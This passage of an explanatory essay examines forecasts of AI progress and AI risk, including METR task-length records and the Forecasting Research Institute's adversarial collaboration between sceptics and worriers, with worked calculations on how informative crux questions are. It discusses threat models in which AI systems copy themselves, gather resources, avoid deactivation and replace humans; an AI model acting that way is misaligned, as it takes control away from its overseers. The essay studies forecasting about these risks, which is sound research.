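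The panel's forecasts of METR's task lengths also look too low. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exceeded the public's forecast with more than seven months left in the year. Since the record can only rise, the experts' forecast will probably be too low as well. Anyone who answered in the last three days could have seen the new result, so the forecasts may look slightly better than they should.

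The same survey asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, who this time expected faster progress. The experts' two medians imply a sharp slowdown. They expected task length to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, about 1.2 doublings, within eight months, but allowed more than three years for the next 1.2 doublings, from 3.4 to 8 hours. Some experts may have expected progress to stall, but the two medians may also come from different people, so they don't prove that any individual's forecasts were incoherent.

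### Predictions that rivals share

These records favour people who expected fast progress in AI capabilities. They provide much weaker support for any particular account of what happens afterwards, because many accounts make similar predictions about the early stages.

AI 2027 has two endings, which share every event up to the committee's vote in 2027. If all those events happened, the likelihood ratio between the ending in which nearly everyone dies and the ending in which humans survive would be exactly 1.

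AI 2027's authors also agree about much of the near future with their best-known critics, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in Asterisk, the two sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. *My AI Predictions for 2027* lists a sceptic's expectations for the end of that year, and one of AI 2027's authors agreed with most of them as a median forecast.

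Second Thoughts claimed that the explosive and gradual views of AI "do not diverge" in their predictions before strong AGI. Lifland objected that this would mean no evidence could favour either view until then, and the blog's author changed the claim to say that the views don't diverge much. Lifland expects useful evidence before strong AGI, but thinks it will need careful interpretation and worries that people won't change their minds without something more obvious.

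An invented example shows the difference that partial overlap makes. A reader considers three accounts of the future and asks how likely each makes a first chapter of fast progress in programming:

| Account | Before | Chance of the first chapter | After the chapter comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, then AI takes over | 10% | 60% | 12% |
| Fast progress, and people keep control | 20% | 60% | 24% |
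| Gradual change | 70% | 45% | 64% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the first two columns in that row, divided by the sum of the products for all rows, 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.315 = 0.495. Takeover has become slightly more likely, but so has the account in which people keep control, which is still twice as likely as takeover.

The claims that would separate those two accounts are the hardest to grade. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argues that benchmarks and revenue can be graded exactly, but nobody can check whether a model was "aligned" until something goes badly wrong. *Situational Awareness*, a well-known 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, also made predictions that can't be graded yet, including an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists that prediction as "pending" and the arrival of artificial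 general intelligence by 2027 as "open". It marks as wrong the series' claim that the United States would have a durable lead in algorithms.

Forecasters score capabilities so often because companies publish dated, numerical benchmark results every few weeks. These results are useful evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, but Lifland and Erdil could both have forecast every benchmark in the 2025 survey perfectly and still have disagreed by decades about the arrival date. Two people who agreed on the date could also disagree about whether anyone would survive powerful AI.

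## Sceptics and worriers on AI: finding questions that would separate them

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe to look together for questions that might change their minds. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

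The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 worriers. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's earlier tournament and had given good reasons. The worriers were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far forecasters and experts disagree in general.

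The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic gave this a 0.10% chance and the median worrier 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worrier 31. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator, and tried to summarise that person's views. By the end, each group could list most of the other's main arguments. After the earlier tournament, some critics had suggested that the superforecasters hadn't engaged with the case for concern, but that now looks like a poor explanation for the disagreement. Debate contributed little even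 to the small convergence in forecasts. Of the six worriers who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments had begun to respond to AI.

The groups also disagreed about disasters that would kill most people but not everyone. The median worrier gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

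### How to value a crux

Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger disputed question. Nearly all had to resolve by 2030. Participants and organisers thought of about 250 and made ten-minute forecasts on the 33 most promising. They spent about an hour each on four questions, one of which ran to 2070.

A useful crux has to be able to move someone's forecast, and the answer that would move it has to be reasonably likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives some crux a 25% chance of settling as "yes", in which case she would raise her forecast to 26%. Her forecast after a "no" must then be

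(0.20 − 0.25 × 0.26) ÷ 0.75 = 18%

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants only for the "yes" forecast and calculated the "no" forecast from the other numbers. The average of Anna's two possible forecasts is still 20%. If she expected the answer to raise her forecast on average, she should have raised it already.

Her forecast would rise by 6 percentage points after a "yes" and fall by 2 after a "no", so the expected squared change is

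0.25 × 0.06² + 0.75 × 0.02² = 0.0009 + 0.0003 = 0.0012

This is the same sum as Murphy's resolution. The crux divides the futures that Anna considers possible into a quarter with a catastrophe rate of 26% and three quarters with a rate of 18%. The base rate is 20%, so her uncertainty term is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The crux would remove 0.0012 ÷ 0.16 = 0.75% of that uncertainty and improve her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1588.

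This calculation uses only Anna's own estimates, so it measures how much she expects to learn. She could be wrong about the chance of a "yes", the risk of catastrophe or the connection between them.

Rosenberg and colleagues valued cruxes on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to using resolution under the log score. They thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The choice of scale makes almost no difference for Anna, since the crux removes 0.72% of her uncertainty on the logarithmic scale. But suppose Ben puts the risk at 0.1%, gives a crux a 1% chance of settling as "yes", and would raise his forecast to 1% if it did. The crux removes 0.08% of his uncertainty under the Brier score and 1.8% under the log score, over twenty times as much.

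Ben's low starting forecast also limits the chance he can give to news that would raise it a lot. If he gave more than a 10% chance to news that would raise his forecast to 1%, his forecast should already be above 0.1%. A sceptic can easily name events that would alarm them, but has to consider those events unlikely.

The median worrier's best question would remove 5.3% of their uncertainty, and the median sceptic's would remove 9.5%. Even these figures are probably too high, because the highest of about three dozen rough estimates tends to be an overestimate.

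### One percentage point

The question that did most to bring the groups together was about dangerous capabilities. It asked whether ARC Evals (now called METR) or a project with similar objectives would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The study paired every sceptic with every worrier, and for 49 of the 121 pairs, some version of this question was the best available for reducing disagreement.

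The study's main estimate comes from the median pair, who appear under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, a worrier | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The study combined their two chances of a "yes" into one, 22.17%, by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap after the question settles is then

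0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

which is one percentage point less than the gap today. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, or 1.2 points less. They seem to have calculated a reduction of 5.35% on their logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in percentage points. On either figure, one of the best questions that 22 people could find would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

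A "yes" would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake's view would hardly change. The gap is still expected to narrow on average, because evaluators probably won't find these abilities, and Yael would then become less worried.

Only Blake would expect the gap to narrow. With Yael's 31.5% chance of a "yes", the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9. Yael expects her own forecast to stay the same on average, as Anna did, whereas Blake expects it to fall. If they had agreed on the chance of a "yes", neither would have expected the gap in percentage points to narrow.

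The group medians differed more than this pair did. The median worrier gave a "yes" a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. A "yes" would therefore favour the worriers by a likelihood ratio of 25, and a "no" would favour the sceptics by 0.99 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3. By that measure, the question could be a much stronger test than the olympiad bet, where the ratio was 2. But even after a "yes", the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the median worrier at 25%.

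### What would count as a "yes"

The answer depends on what evaluators conclude, so an alarming incident wouldn't be enough. METR would obviously qualify as an evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, presumably would too. The evaluators would have to find all three abilities. Suppose they reported that a model could copy itself to a rented server and earn the money to pay for it, but that engineers could always shut the copy down. That would cover only the first two.

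Conflicting evidence on autonomous replication, like that in the review by Uuk and colleagues, wouldn't be enough for a "yes" either. Rosenberg and colleagues also set out more detailed criteria. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong complained that one of these was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of engineers by human standards.

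A yes-or-no question with several conditions can also give credit to the wrong side. Suppose a worrier and a sceptic had divided the possible findings more finely, with these invented probabilities:

| Finding by 2030 | Worrier | Sceptic | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one of the abilities | 40% | 80% | 2 for the sceptic |
| Two of the three | 35% | 19% | 1.8 for the worrier |
| All three | 25% | 1% | 25 for the worrier |

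If evaluators find two of the abilities, the worrier's forecast was better. But the original question would settle as "no". The worrier gave that outcome 75% and the sceptic gave it 99%, so the result would favour the sceptic by 1.3 to 1. Forecasters who want to learn from partial results need to give probabilities for them in advance.

Participants also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. One sceptic pointed out that a model might only just have the three abilities, might never use them outside a test and might not harm anyone if it did. Some worriers would have become more worried, because a "yes" would suggest that powerful AI was coming sooner. Others would have become less worried, because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time. Participants may also have pictured different events for a "yes". A worrier might imagine an AI system holding out against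 a government, while a sceptic imagines a model that only technically meets the criteria. They could then give different answers and still react the same way to what happened.

### Beyond 2030

The groups agreed closely about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worrier gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worrier expected this in 2045 and the median sceptic in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

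Some sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still require people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others expected robots to improve much more slowly than software, or thought people might decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the median worrier.

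The groups came closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. Apart from extinction, these harms included AI halving the human population or making people's lives very bad on average. These were the median forecasts:

| Period | Worriers | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these harms by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

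So a large part of the disagreement is about when AI would do serious damage. A sceptic who expects trouble in the 2200s has no reason to expect warning signs by 2030, and a decade without any would hardly count against that view. The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because they list medians.

Timing doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though. The median worrier gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. Since the groups were almost equally confident that powerful AI would exist by then, they must have disagreed about what goals it would have, what it could do or how well people would respond.

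Sceptics and worriers disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, but the question was less useful than it first seemed because participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for AI risk. The median worrier gave it a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and every worrier gave a higher probability than any sceptic. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought that AI useful enough to produce such growth would be dangerous, while others thought the growth would show that people could control powerful AI.

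### The burden of proof

The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the worriers argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it. The chance of all five is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

If five independent steps each have a 50% chance of happening, the risk of catastrophe is about 3% when catastrophe requires all five and about 97% when survival does. Sceptics and worriers could therefore agree about how uncertain each step is and still disagree widely about the risk. Choosing between these accounts requires knowing what happens by default once AI is much more capable than people.

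Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has lasted hundreds of thousands of years. Many worriers started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans arrived, and thought it would be strange for people to keep living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

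These starting points determine how much evidence a person needs. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic's odds would have to rise about 208-fold. If evaluators found all three dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold rise in the odds. A typical sceptic would need more than two independent surprises of that size to reach the worriers' final forecast.

Readers argued about the burden of proof in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. One suggested that the worriers relied on long theoretical arguments because they were predicting a break with the past, while sceptics could point to the historical record. Another replied that this didn't make such arguments more reliable, and that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records.

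That is a fair reason for worriers to be less confident. But the organisers had recruited these sceptics partly because their forecasts were low, so their refusal to change those forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be from randomly chosen superforecasters. Most of their track records also come from questions that were settled within about two years. A third reader asked whether the worriers trust long arguments on every subject or only on AI, which could be tested. If people who reason this way also forecast other unprecedented events well, the sceptics would have a reason to take the method more seriously.

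### Searching for better questions

The participants may have missed the best cruxes. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic search. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change it and said by how much. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how the forecast would change if an event happened.

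McCaslin and colleagues turned these events into 75 questions. Eight forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their forecast of extinction. Seven were official superforecasters, and the eighth had a comparable record. The researchers then compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

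The best question settling by 2030 was whether AI systems would take away people's rights or property on a large scale, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Learning the answer would, on average, remove 3.55% of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions.

Asking experts for informative questions seems to work, but the comparison was a weak test, because questions on forecasting sites are mostly about events that interest users and aren't chosen for what they reveal about extinction. An average over eight people can also depend heavily on one of them. If one forecaster valued a question at 20% and the other seven at 0.5%, the average would be 2.9%, almost six times the value most of them gave. The eight were also relatively sceptical about AI risk. The experts put more value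 on questions about whether people had succeeded in aligning AI.

A more basic problem is that both studies relied on people's predictions of how they would change their own minds, and some of these predictions were unstable. One question in the adversarial collaboration asked whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When worriers had ten minutes to think, their median forecast of existential catastrophe after a "yes" was 37%. With an hour, it was 17%, so a "yes" went from raising their forecast to lowering it. One worrier said 90% and another 6%.

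Worriers also often said that particular AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much. But during the project, several lowered their forecasts because politicians were paying more attention to AI. When the 2030 questions settle, researchers can check whether participants change their forecasts as they said they would.

### What a fair test needs

A question fairly tests two threat models only if both sides write down their probabilities before the answer is known, and those probabilities differ. The question must also follow from the threat models, and each side must say how much either answer would change its view. The olympiad bet met the first two requirements, but it had little to do with whether AI would be dangerous.

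The questions in the adversarial collaboration show why meeting only some of these requirements isn't enough. The figures are group medians:

| By 2030 | Chance of "yes": worriers, sceptics | Worriers' risk if "yes", if "no" | Sceptics' risk if "yes", if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5%, 5% | 2%, 23.8% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80%, 10% | 21%, 21% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
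| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Evaluators find all three dangerous abilities | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |

Solving alignment would transform the worriers' outlook, but both groups thought it equally likely, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 whether or not researchers succeeded. The worriers would also have chosen the panel that judged any solution, which gave sceptics little reason to trust its verdict.

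The groups differed widely on the question about compulsory tests. A "yes" would favour the worriers by 8 to 1, and a "no" would favour the sceptics by 4.5 to 1. Yet the median person in each group said the answer wouldn't change their view of catastrophe at all, so the question would test which group understood American politics better.

Of the questions that would settle by 2030, the most informative for the worriers was the one about the five alignment researchers. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the earlier tournament would, in 2030, put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Both groups were mainly waiting to see whether people like themselves changed their minds. A change in a panel's opinion may reflect important news, but it doesn't show what that news is. If the panel members are also waiting for one another to change their minds, the answer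 adds no information.

The question about dangerous abilities comes closest to a fair test. The groups gave it very different probabilities, and many threat models involve AI systems that gather resources and resist being switched off. But the question covers only abilities, while the worriers' threat models also include claims about what an AI system would choose to do. A better test would add a question about whether models use these abilities when nobody has asked them to, with both sides agreeing beforehand on what would count.

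The promised changes are also small enough to be hard to distinguish from the effects of other news. After a "no", the median worrier would drop from 25% to about 23%. Over the study's eight weeks, the same group's median fell by five points, partly because of events unrelated to any crux. Researchers who want to see whether a particular answer changed people's minds would have to ask for their forecasts shortly before and shortly after the answer became known.

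### Changing the model afterwards

Someone may object that none of this can refute a threat model, because its supporters can always adjust it to fit what happened. Researchers do tend to keep their theories. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had worked with their opponents rarely gave up their original theory, though many ended up with a more nuanced version. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% that they hadn't and 41% that it was complicated.

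Adjusting a model can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna's threat model comes in an early version, which gives a 90% chance that dangerous abilities appear by 2030, and a late version, which gives 10%. She thinks the two equally likely, so she forecasts 50%. If the abilities don't appear, Bayes' rule gives the late version a probability of

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

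She can keep her threat model and expect the danger later. But if Ben gave "no" a 90% chance and she gave it 50%, the result favours his forecast over hers by a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. Her revision doesn't change that, because the comparison uses the forecast she made before she knew the answer.

A model that can explain any outcome does badly on this kind of test. If Anna's supporters could explain either answer to every question equally well, they should have given each answer 50%. A rival who gives 80% to the correct answer each time gains a factor of 1.6 per question, and after five independent questions is ahead by 1.6⁵ ≈ 10 to 1.

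People can still change their models after writing down forecasts, but those forecasts show how much support the old version lost. The new version can regain some of that support only if people use it to make new forecasts, such as a probability that the dangerous abilities will appear by 2035.
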